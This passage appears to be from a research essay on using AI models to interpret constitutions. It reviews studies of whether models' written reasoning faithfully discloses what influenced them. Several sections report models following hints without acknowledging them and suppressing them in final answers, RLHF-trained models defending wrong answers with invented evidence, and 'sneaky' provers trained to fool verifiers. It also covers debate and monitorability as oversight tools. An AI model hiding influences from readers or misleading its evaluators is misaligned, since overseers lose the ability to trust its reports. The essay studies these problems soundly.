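| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

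The two hints that were disclosed least often are similar to normal influences on a court, its own earlier decisions and the opinion of a respected scholar. Exam questions are very different from constitutional cases, so the percentages may not carry over. But if the pattern does, a model's reasons would be more likely to reveal an improper influence than an ordinary one that had led it away from the text.

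Young mentions a related result by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Reviewers who mainly investigate rulings they dislike could therefore overestimate how much the reasons disclose.

A disclosure rate also doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. Qwen3.5-27B followed hints 44.6% of the time and disclosed the hint in 68.3% of those cases, so it followed a hint without disclosing it on roughly 14 of every 100 hinted questions. Seed-1.6-Flash disclosed far less often but followed hints only 22.4% of the time, so its figure is about the same. The figure for MiniMax-M2.5 is about 5. Someone choosing a model to interpret a constitution should look at this combined figure, since a model that rarely follows hints has less to disclose.

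Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that an incomplete chain of thought may help people monitor a model even if it does not exactly match the computation behind it. A critic can also use it to test whether a rule follows from the constitutional text, just as she can use a judge's stated reasons when they are not what led to the ruling.

### Longer reasoning and the final answer

The Anthropic researchers found that unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, which counts against the assumption that a model reveals more when it writes more. But Young found no consistent relationship between length and disclosure across the twelve models he tested. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B typically wrote 951 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning and disclosed 84.9% of influences, while OLMo-3-7B-Think typically wrote 3,818 tokens and disclosed 56.9%.

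Both findings can be true. Anthropic compared longer and shorter texts by the same model, whereas Young compared models that differ in many ways besides how much they write. Neither comparison shows that length itself makes reasons less faithful. Hard questions may lead a model both to write more and to rely on hints, just as hard cases produce both long majority opinions and dissents. A better experiment would have the same model justify the same rulings in 200 words and in 4,000, and compare how often each version mentions the hint.

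Where a model discloses the hint may matter more than how much it writes. Most of the models Young tested produce a chain of thought and then a separate final answer for the user. Young searched both texts for words that refer to the hint, which is a rougher measure than Claude Sonnet 4's judgment.

| Model | Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
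| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 87.5% | 28.6% |

Young concludes that models recognise the influence of hints and systematically suppress it in their answers. But the data can be explained without deliberate suppression. His prompt asked the model to select one option, and a short answer may leave out the hint along with nearly everything else. Whatever the cause, readers who see only the final answer will miss most of the disclosures.

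This resembles the French arrangement, where the internal paper is candid and the published text omits its contents. An AI interpreter's opinion would be its final answer, and it could run to forty pages without mentioning something in the chain of thought. Final answers can also disclose less even when the reasoning discloses more. The reasoning of DeepSeek's newer model disclosed more than R1's by Claude Sonnet 4's count, but its final answers mentioned the hint far less often than R1's did. Founders who want faithful reasons should publish both the chain of thought and the opinion, and test each separately.

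### Constitutional opinions for either side

A model deciding a constitutional case receives many instructions that could work in the same way as the artificial hints in an exam question. Coan and Surden asked two leading models of 2024, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to decide the questions in two recent US Supreme Court cases. *Dobbs* concerned bans on abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb, and *Students for Fair Admissions* concerned the use of race in university admissions. Each model had to act as a Justice applying the law as it stood on 1 June 2022, before either ruling, and write a three-page opinion that began with a yes or a no.

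Coan and Surden varied only the method of interpretation in the prompt. Originalism here means following what the words meant to the public when the provision was adopted. The longer description added that this meaning is often unclear and that judges may then turn to precedent and moral reasoning. The two models' answers matched each other every time.

| Method in the prompt | Are all such abortion bans unconstitutional? | Should the court forbid the use of race in admissions? |
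|---|---|---|
| None given | Yes | No |
| Liberal, with a meaning that develops over time | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long description | Yes | Yes |

The last entry in the table is doubtful. Coan and Surden write in their discussion that the models followed precedent on both questions under the long description, which would make that entry a "no."

The Constitution was the same in every prompt, so the instruction changed I, the extra premises that lead from the text to the rule. The abortion answer reversed when the instruction switched from the short account of originalism to the long one, although a judge could honestly call either account originalist. A reader who saw only the finished opinion might find its reasoning sound and never learn that whoever prompted the model had chosen its premises. Coan and Surden call this the "law of conservation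 of judgment". The value judgments remain when a model decides a case, but they can move into the prompt, where the public may not see them.

Developers place hidden instructions before every user's question, and some products store facts about each user. Both are harder to find than a prompt typed by a judge. Coan and Surden imagine a model that has recorded a judge's preference for originalism and later gives her an originalist answer that she did not ask for. The stored preference is a hint in the sense used in the faithfulness tests, and an opinion that defended originalism on its merits would not reveal it.

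The affirmative action answer may be a real example of a departure from the text. Coan and Surden report a fairly strong academic consensus that the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment allows affirmative action, yet both models, told to follow original meaning, concluded that it was unconstitutional. Coan and Surden suspect that the models followed a link in their training data between originalism and political conservatism. If so, the opinions gave historical reasons for a result that came from a political association. Coan and Surden admit that they can't be sure, and some originalists would reject the supposed consensus. Repeating the test with issues where original meaning favours a liberal result would help to settle the question.

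Coan and Surden then presented standard counterarguments to each answer, and both models reversed their answers in all eight cases. On abortion, Coan and Surden pointed out, among other things, that the Constitution never mentions it and that the states widely prohibited it when they adopted the Fourteenth Amendment. They thought any first-year law student could have made these arguments.

The experiment's design made the reversals likely. Coan and Surden supplied arguments for one side only and told the model to rewrite its decision, which a model might take as a request for a different result. They did not test whether weak or irrelevant counterarguments worked equally well. They describe the exercise as an illustration and warn against generalising from it. Still, each model wrote a reasoned opinion for each side of the same question, so a well-argued opinion from such a model is poor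 evidence that the text supports its conclusion.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, use a design closer to a real hearing. They choose fifteen appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge dissented, taking the dissent as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree. Models of varying skill argue each side, and another model decides. They change the order of the arguments and also measure how far the deciding model's decision depends on the quality of the advocates.

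Their standard demands more than consistency. A judge must be open to persuasion, or she does not really hear the parties, but she must not always agree with the better advocate, because that leaves the decision to whoever can afford one. They find that adding an opposing advocate changes how persuadable a model appears, so the one-sided reversals of 2024 may not predict what would happen in a contested case. They also cite research in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade, though that research mostly covered factual, moral and policy questions.

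### The same question in different words

Some lawyers want to use models for the narrower task of finding a word's ordinary meaning. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked ChatGPT and other models in 2024 whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He reasoned that models learn from an enormous range of writing and so may reflect how ordinary people use words.

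In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) put 138 invented insurance disputes to fifteen models, wording each question in nine ways. For example, they reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", asked whether the person was *not* covered, or asked whether the model agreed with a statement. All nine wordings produced the same ruling in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

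That figure makes the better models look worse than they were, because the models tested include GPT-2, from 2019, and several very small ones. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same ruling for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Four of the wordings produced about two thirds of the minority answers across all models, and three of those four involve negation or disagreement. A model that misreads a double negative is answering the wrong question, which is a serious fault but doesn't show that its understanding of "landscaping" is unstable. Even without those four wordings, the models were unanimous in only about a third of cases.

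The researchers also had answers from more than a thousand Americans to the same disputes. With the best wording, GPT-4's output predicted the majority view 83% of the time, after the researchers adjusted the threshold to fit the human data. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time.

None of the fifteen was a reasoning model, and all had to answer without a chain of thought. Purushothama and colleagues accept that newer models might do better. But they also cite a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, in which commercial models that reasoned before answering sometimes gave different answers when asked the same legal question in exactly the same words. A reader with only one opinion cannot tell whether a second run would have gone the other way, however carefully she checks the argument.

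Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, trace this kind of instability to particular words. In one example, a prenuptial agreement measured the length of a marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who favour using models to interpret contracts, had found that an OpenAI model gave the word "second" a probability of about 95%. When Grimmelmann and his co-authors asked a later version the same question, the odds were more than two to one in favour of "first". With that same version, the odds became five to one in favour of "second" if its sentence began "the date of the" instead of just "the".

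When the choice was presented as options A and B, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 models mostly picked A, whatever it stood for. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less sensitive to the order, but swapping the spouses' names, "Mark" and "Jennie", changed how often these models gave a definite answer from about 20% to about 50%.

The trampoline case shows how written reasons can affect a ruling without explaining it. Newsom first asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether the trampoline qualified, and it answered yes. Grimmelmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same two questions and it answered no. They found that the answer depended heavily on the wording of the definition, which the model produces partly at random. If the definition ended its list of examples with "other features", a yes was three times as likely as a no. Putting the word "landscaping" in quotation marks after an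 opening "the" made a no much more likely. A lawyer might accept the first difference in wording as a reason, since a catch-all phrase makes a definition broader, but would not accept the second.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning, without a shortcut around it. In the trampoline case, the written definition did influence the answer, so the reasoning might pass this test, even though part of that influence came from punctuation. That is not enough for a critic, who needs the premises she reads in an opinion to have affected the result because of what they mean.

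Supporters had already answered some of these objections. According to Grimmelmann and colleagues, Arbel and Hoffman claim that models are cheap, quick and "good enough" for many contract disputes, and leave the final choice of meaning to the judge. They advise judges to check one model against another, and expect more advanced models to converge. In a later case, Newsom ran each query ten times and described models as an aid to use alongside dictionaries.

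Repeating a query shows how often the answer changes, which makes it a good remedy for randomness. The evidence also gives some support to Arbel and Hoffman's prediction. GPT-4 was far more consistent than the small models in the insurance disputes, and Coan and Surden's two models agreed on every constitutional question. However, models can agree because they share a mistake. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 both favoured option A, and both of Coan and Surden's models gave an originalist answer on affirmative action that most academics would apparently reject. The standard for "good enough" should also be higher for a constitution than for a small contract dispute, because a wrong reading of a constitution may bind everyone for decades.

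All these results come from models released before 2025, some of them long before. GPT-5-era systems may be less sensitive to the order of options or the name of a spouse. The influence of a model's instructions is harder to fix by improving the model, because developers train models to follow instructions.

### Naming an article and depending on it

Language models can cite a legal text as easily as French judges do in a visa. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether the models' rulings depend on the authority they cite. The researchers kept the facts of a case fixed, replaced the legal authority in the question, and checked whether the verdict changed.

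In the paper's example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without his consent. The model must decide first whether this violated article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violated article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. The facts clearly raise a problem under article 8 but not under article 3. A model that applies the article it is asked about should therefore find a violation of article 8 and no violation of article 3.

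The researchers gave six models thirty real cases involving these two articles. The models were all open-weight, with 8 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

| Model | Named the article | Correct verdicts | Verdict changed with the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 88.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 82.8% | 31.0% |
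| Legal-Δ-14B, trained for legal reasoning | 96.7% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 69.0% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 66.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 48.1% | 40.7% |

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor guide to whether the verdict depends on it. Even a perfect model would not score 100% in the last column, so the gap between that column and the second is less striking than it looks. Half of the thirty cases involved a violation of article 8. If none involved a violation of article 3, a model that got everything right would change its verdict in exactly fifteen cases, or 50%. With so few cases, only Qwen3-14B's result was clearly below that. The researchers recognise that two articles can properly lead to the same verdict, and regard cases where the correct verdicts differ as a cleaner test.

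Rewording the question without changing the article also altered 14% to 23% of the verdicts in the five models tested. Changing the article had a larger effect in all five. So the article did influence these models, though some of the changes in the table are probably due to instability.

Another test gave the model American decisions with the court's holding removed and asked it to choose the holding from five candidates. When Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", the model changed its choice in at most 21.7% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the surrounding text stayed the same and usually describes what the precedent is about. A good lawyer could often pick the right holding without the case's name, and would be right to keep her answer when the name changed.

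The researchers also estimated when each model settled on a verdict. After every sentence of reasoning, they decoded the model's internal state to see which verdict it favoured, counting a verdict as favoured only if it scored at least 1.5 times as high as the other. They considered the model to have settled at the first sentence after which the favoured verdict never changed. No model in the table settled before naming the article, but this offers little reassurance because the models usually repeated the article from the question in their opening sentence. After settling, they named it again in only 20% to 70% of cases.

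For the small models in this experiment, the visa therefore showed little more than that the model had repeated the question. A reader needed further evidence to know whether the article had shaped the ruling. Even when a verdict depends on article 8, the model may have misread the article.

### Rulings written as syllogisms

If a model's free-form reasoning is hard to trust, researchers can require a stricter form. Jiang and Yang proposed this in *Legal syllogism prompting* (2023), a paper on predicting the outcomes of court cases. They prompt the model to write out the rule, the facts and the result in that order, as in an old French judgment.

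This layout could help a critic find the rule quickly. But researchers who score the method by how well it predicts outcomes are testing only the last line. Imagine a constitution that requires the assembly to "sit in public". The assembly has met behind locked doors with no cameras, and a court has ruled the meeting unconstitutional. A model could produce either of these syllogisms:

- **Rule A**: every sitting must be open to spectators. This one was not, so it was unconstitutional.
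- **Rule B**: every sitting must be broadcast. This one was not, so it was unconstitutional.

Rule A and Rule B both match the court's result, so both would get full marks for accuracy. But the words "in public" support Rule A much better than Rule B. The next sitting held before a full gallery without cameras would violate Rule B. A model could predict every past judgment correctly and still produce rules that depart from the text.

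Testing the logic would not distinguish the two rules either. Sadhu and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues (2026), who used a formal solver to check whether a model's stated reasoning about a contract entails its answer. Both rules in the example pass this check. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* has a related measure called sufficiency, meaning that the written reasoning could determine the answer. A complete syllogism is sufficient by its form alone, even if the model chose the result first and added the premises later.

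A better check is to alter the premises and see whether the result changes with them. Sadhu and colleagues cite experiments by Somov and colleagues (2026), who changed an intermediate step in the output of twelve models and asked the models to continue. The final predictions often stayed the same. If a model still rules against the closed sitting after Rule A is replaced with "sittings may be closed", then Rule A did not produce the ruling.

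Developers could also train models to write syllogisms by rewarding them when the result is correct. But in the Anthropic study, according to Young, training on results alone made the models' reasoning only modestly more faithful, and the improvement levelled off. In settings where training taught a model to exploit hints for a higher score, the hints appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. A developer who rewarded correct results in syllogistic form might get tidy syllogisms whose major premises had little to do with the rulings.

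Some researchers now assess the legal reasoning itself. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on European human rights cases, treats sound reasoning as more important than correct prediction, since a model may disagree with the court because a case is truly ambiguous. For its reasoning to count as appropriate, the model must interpret the facts and apply the relevant articles by the standards in the court's case law. This test would catch many false major premises, but not one that the court had adopted in an earlier departure from the Convention.

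Each of these methods checks a different part of a ruling:

| Question | Method | Error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the result match the court's? | Outcome prediction, as in Jiang and Yang | A wrong rule that gives the right result |
| Does the result follow from the reasons? | Formal solver, as in Wang and colleagues | A false rule, validly applied |
| Does the verdict depend on the named article? | Changing the article, as in Sadhu and colleagues | A misreading of the article |
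| Does the reasoning follow the case law? | Review of the argument, as in the GPT-5.4 study | An error in the case law |

None of these experiments directly tests the interpretive step from the words of the text to the rule. A researcher could test it by adapting the method of Sadhu and colleagues, changing the wording of an article while keeping its number and the facts the same. In the invented constitution, "shall sit in public" might become "shall publish a record of its sittings". If a model still produced Rule A, it would be getting the rule from somewhere other than the text, perhaps from the many real constitutions in its training data. Asking the model to state I on a separate line, between the article and the rule, would then show whether it had invented a premise to connect them.

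## Experiments on how well readers catch errors in short, long and contested reasoning

Even when a model writes out every premise, an invented one is exposed only if a reader notices it. Researchers have tested this by giving readers reasoning with a known error and counting how many find it. Most of these experiments use exam questions, mathematics or factual claims, so they are better evidence about how people read arguments than about constitutional cases.

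### Volokh's persuasion test

One proposal would make readers' reactions the main test of an AI judge. Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, argues in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that we should in principle accept software as a judge if it regularly wins opinion-writing competitions against human judges and its operators can protect it from hacking. A panel of people would compare the opinions, according to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018). Volokh said in a lecture that it would be hard to justify preferring judges "who are proven to produce a worse work product".

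The proposal has some appeal because nobody can look inside a human judge's head either, and lawyers already assess judges largely by what they write. Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. But a critic doesn't need to know how a model reached its rule, just as she doesn't need to know a judge's motives. She has more reason to worry that a panel might prefer an opinion whose rule doesn't follow from the constitution. Volokh's test can guard against departures from the text only if persuasive opinions also tend to be correct.

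### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. The questions came from academic exams and trivia quizzes, and most participants had no expertise in the exam subjects. In the second of two experiments, the researchers prompted the models for explanations of three lengths. GPT-3.5's explanations had median lengths of 115, 34 and 9 words, and the shortest kind gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

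Readers were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in bare answers, and most confident when the explanation was long. But they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with AUC, the chance that a reader rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. Readers scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, and the statistical test favoured no real difference between the two. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure in the first experiment. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

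Changing the wording helped more than adding length. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, readers were better at recognising doubtful answers, although they did not answer the exam questions more accurately themselves. An AI interpreter could similarly mark the premises it is least sure of.

Even the long explanations were only about half as long as the French judgment on the legacy to a mistress, so this experiment can't show how people read a forty-page opinion. Its readers also had nothing to check the answers against, whereas a constitutional lawyer can consult the constitution.

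A later study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow correct AI advice but did not detectably change how often they overrode wrong advice. People followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one.

How readers use an explanation probably matters too. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, found that people who relied more on the AI's explanations tended to trust it more, while those who relied more on the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. One participant reported checking the evidence because of a lack of trust, so distrust may lead readers to check the sources. If so, a long opinion that readers trust may make them less likely to reread the constitutional article.

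Greater length may even be a sign of error. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared chains of thought from ten reasoning models on mathematical and scientific problems. For the same question, shorter chains were more often correct, perhaps because models write more when they get stuck. A finished opinion differs from a raw chain of thought, but readers could be wrong to take length as evidence of care in either.

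### Missing steps are hard to notice

The old French form leaves out I, the premises that lead from text to rule. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often readers notice this kind of omission. They started with sound chains of reasoning about the morality of scenes shown in a picture and a short text. They then introduced a flaw into some of the chains by removing a crucial step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Each of 800 people read one chain and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

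| Chain of reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Crucial step missing | 39.4% |
| Contradiction inserted | 69.0% |
| Detail invented | 66.3% |

Readers missed about 60% of the omissions. They also caught fewer errors when the explanation sounded confident, and those who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report a problem. Language models given the task had the same weakness. Omissions were also the most common kind of error in the unaltered reasoning of six models.

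The 15.5% also matters because a reader who often objects to sound rulings is easy to ignore. Suppose 5 of every 100 rulings depart from the text by omitting a step, and readers behave as they did in this experiment. A reader would report about 2 of the 5 departures and about 15 of the 95 sound rulings, so about one report in eight would be right. Lawyers would probably do better, but anyone who receives these reports would still need a way to sort them.

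*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives two scores that help explain the result. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether the reasoning contains every step needed to reach the answer. A chain can be easy to follow because its author left out the difficult part. The French judgment of 1999 would score well on legibility, at least with trained readers, but badly on coverage.

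However, Park and colleagues hid their omissions in text that was supposed to be a full explanation. A French lawyer knew that the Cour de cassation would not justify its rule and knew where to look for the gap. Readers may therefore find omissions more easily in an openly terse judgment than in a long opinion that seems complete, although the experiment did not test this.

### When approval becomes the target

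A developer could use Volokh's panel to train the model as well as to test it. Developers already do something similar with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how training models with human feedback affects the people who check their answers. In one task, evaluators saw a story passage and a model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about the story was right. In another, they had ten minutes to test a computer program. Evaluators approved of the models' work more often after the models were trained, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more often correct. In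 one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

These figures should be heavily discounted, because *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) suggests that major bugs may have produced much of the effect. During training, the program cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that gave the ratings never saw the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

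Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three set-ups with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the tendency to gain approval without becoming more correct disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they accept that training on approval can in principle teach a model to mislead people. The bug is a warning for anyone who assesses legal opinions, because a panel that reads the opinions without the constitution and the case file is in much the same position as the rating model that never saw the story.

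Other experiments show that arguments can persuade people without being correct. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz while either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them. Claude raised their scores more than the humans did when it argued for right answers, and lowered them more when it argued for wrong ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that methods that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make their claims less accurate. Among the most persuasive models, the most effective prompt, which encouraged them to use information, significantly reduced the share of accurate claims.

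A good record can make an AI more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded people in 83% of trials, compared with 65% for human persuaders. On the final trials, models with a helpful record succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 74% for models with a mixed one. A good record made almost no difference for human persuaders. An AI interpreter that had ruled soundly for years might therefore meet less resistance if it later departed from the text.

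Volokh could reply that his panel should be harder to fool than a quiz-taker, because it would compare two opinions side by side and could consist of experienced lawyers with plenty of time. But Coan and Surden's models could argue either side of a case, so a winning opinion would not show that its side was right. Organisers could improve the test by including some opinions with planted departures and counting how many the panel found. The test would then measure the panel's ability to detect departures as well as the software's ability to write.

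### Training models to write for a checker

Developers can also reward a model for reasoning that a weaker reader can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They compare the aim to the way we ask courts for clear written opinions. Their method repeats a cycle:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
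2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that do.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, join the material for training the next verifier.

The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training had rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became long and odd, and people judged them less accurately. After several rounds of the full method, people judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as they had judged the untrained model's, even though the model now solved more problems. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, but the researchers describe the pilot that produced this result as potentially flawed.

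Kirchner and colleagues want readers to be able to verify a solution whatever process produced it, so a checkable solution does not necessarily reflect that process faithfully. Their prover also ended up less accurate than one trained for correctness alone, at 60% compared with 80%, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

Kim and Lee try to avoid this drawback by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a weaker model can check. The solver alone got 57.0% of a set of school problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. Their version of the older method got only 22.3%, perhaps partly because the model had no room to reason before writing. The translated solutions were generally shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test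 them on people.

A court could likewise use one model to decide and another to write the opinion. This would be risky if the second model wrote the best case for any result it received, as the drafting system in Shenzhen does. Kim and Lee guard against this by penalising the translator when it makes a wrong answer convincing, but they can do so only because they know the right answers to the mathematics problems. Training an AI interpreter this way would require many rulings, perhaps written for invented constitutions, that people had already sorted into sound ones and departures.

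Shorter reasoning can also leave a weaker reader without enough help. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the opening part of a stronger model's chain of thought and recorded whether they could reach the right answer. The study covered more than 84,000 chains by twelve models, on mathematics, science and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the twelve for how much its reasoning helped. More accurate models tended to help slightly less, even after the researchers controlled for length.

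The concise models in this study mostly ranked in the lower half for helpfulness, probably because they skipped steps that a weaker reader needed. This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues, whose readers gained only confidence from longer explanations, but those readers were judging an answer they mostly could not check, while the small models were trying to finish a problem. More text is likely to help readers who work through it and to reassure those who don't. Roytburg and colleagues also found that their measure predicted weak models' ability to verify mathematics and logic better than their ability to verify reasoning that depended on facts, and a constitutional opinion contains both kinds of reasoning.

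### Debate as a counterpart of dissent

The closest tested AI counterpart to a dissent is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed, as in a unanimous opinion.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes conflicting early results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make people more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and Khan and colleagues then found that debates between stronger models helped weaker ones in the same situation. But Kenton and colleagues (2024) found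 that debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see everything.

Readers of constitutional rulings can see the article, so an opponent who only quotes it adds little. But they often haven't seen the drafting history or the full file, and a dissenter who has can tell them something new, as Sutherland did in *Blaisdell*.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on scientific and technological subjects that few people know about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each human participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. They also ran the test with language models as judges.

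| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, one advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, debate followed by a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The opponent seems to have helped people, though less than the gains suggest. The debate group started ten points below the group with one advocate and finished about nine points above it. The 57.6% figure is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. The researchers say people's learning carried over to related questions, but that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be chance. Results for model judges varied widely. Most settings showed no comparable gain, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be chance.

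In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, model judges prompted to imitate particular people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use a form of debate that is closer to a real dissent. One model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agrees unless it finds something wrong. In most earlier experiments, researchers assigned the positions, so one debater always argued for the wrong answer.

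In three of five combinations of models, a weaker model judged the proposed solutions more accurately when it had a critic. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two combinations, the critic made no detectable difference. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge checks the criticism. In the two combinations where the critic didn't help, judges checked much less of the reasoning after seeing the criticism, and they treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself.

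Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and an objection about a program is easier to test than one about the purpose of a constitutional clause. Still, the second condition probably applies to readers of dissents. A reader who counts the dissenters without examining their argument learns that the ruling was controversial, but not whether it departed from the text.

Elasky and colleagues also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from further rounds of argument. A court on a tight budget could therefore publish one short objection with each ruling and skip the exchange of replies.

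### When the dissenter makes the same mistake

A human dissenter has a different mind from her colleagues, even if they had the same training. A second AI model may have learned from much the same data as the first, and a copy of the first has learned from exactly the same data.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models answered a multiple-choice legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

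Yet at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, and nobody knew in advance which model to believe. But the figure suggests that a court using many models should publish the minority's reasons along with the majority's answer, since readers would sometimes find a correct objection that had been outvoted.

Choosing a different developer's model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong in one dataset. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so two leading models might be particularly likely to miss the same departure. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 also shared some high-confidence wrong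 answers with several Claude models, but that comparison covered only 46 science questions, and some of its results were not statistically significant.

Founders could avoid some of this problem by ordering a model to attack every ruling. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment were copies of one model, but one of them always argued for the correct statement because the researchers told it to. An assigned opponent does not need to notice an error before it starts looking for objections. But it will also object to sound rulings, so readers learn nothing from the mere fact that it objected. Dissent from a critic that is free to agree is more informative, but that critic may stay silent because it has made the same mistake.

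The same trade-off affects panels. Carro and colleagues found that when similar judges deliberated, minorities who started with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities who started with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. A court of several AI judges should therefore record each judge's view before deliberation, because a judge with a correct dissent may abandon it during deliberation.

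### An invented example: the ninety-day decree

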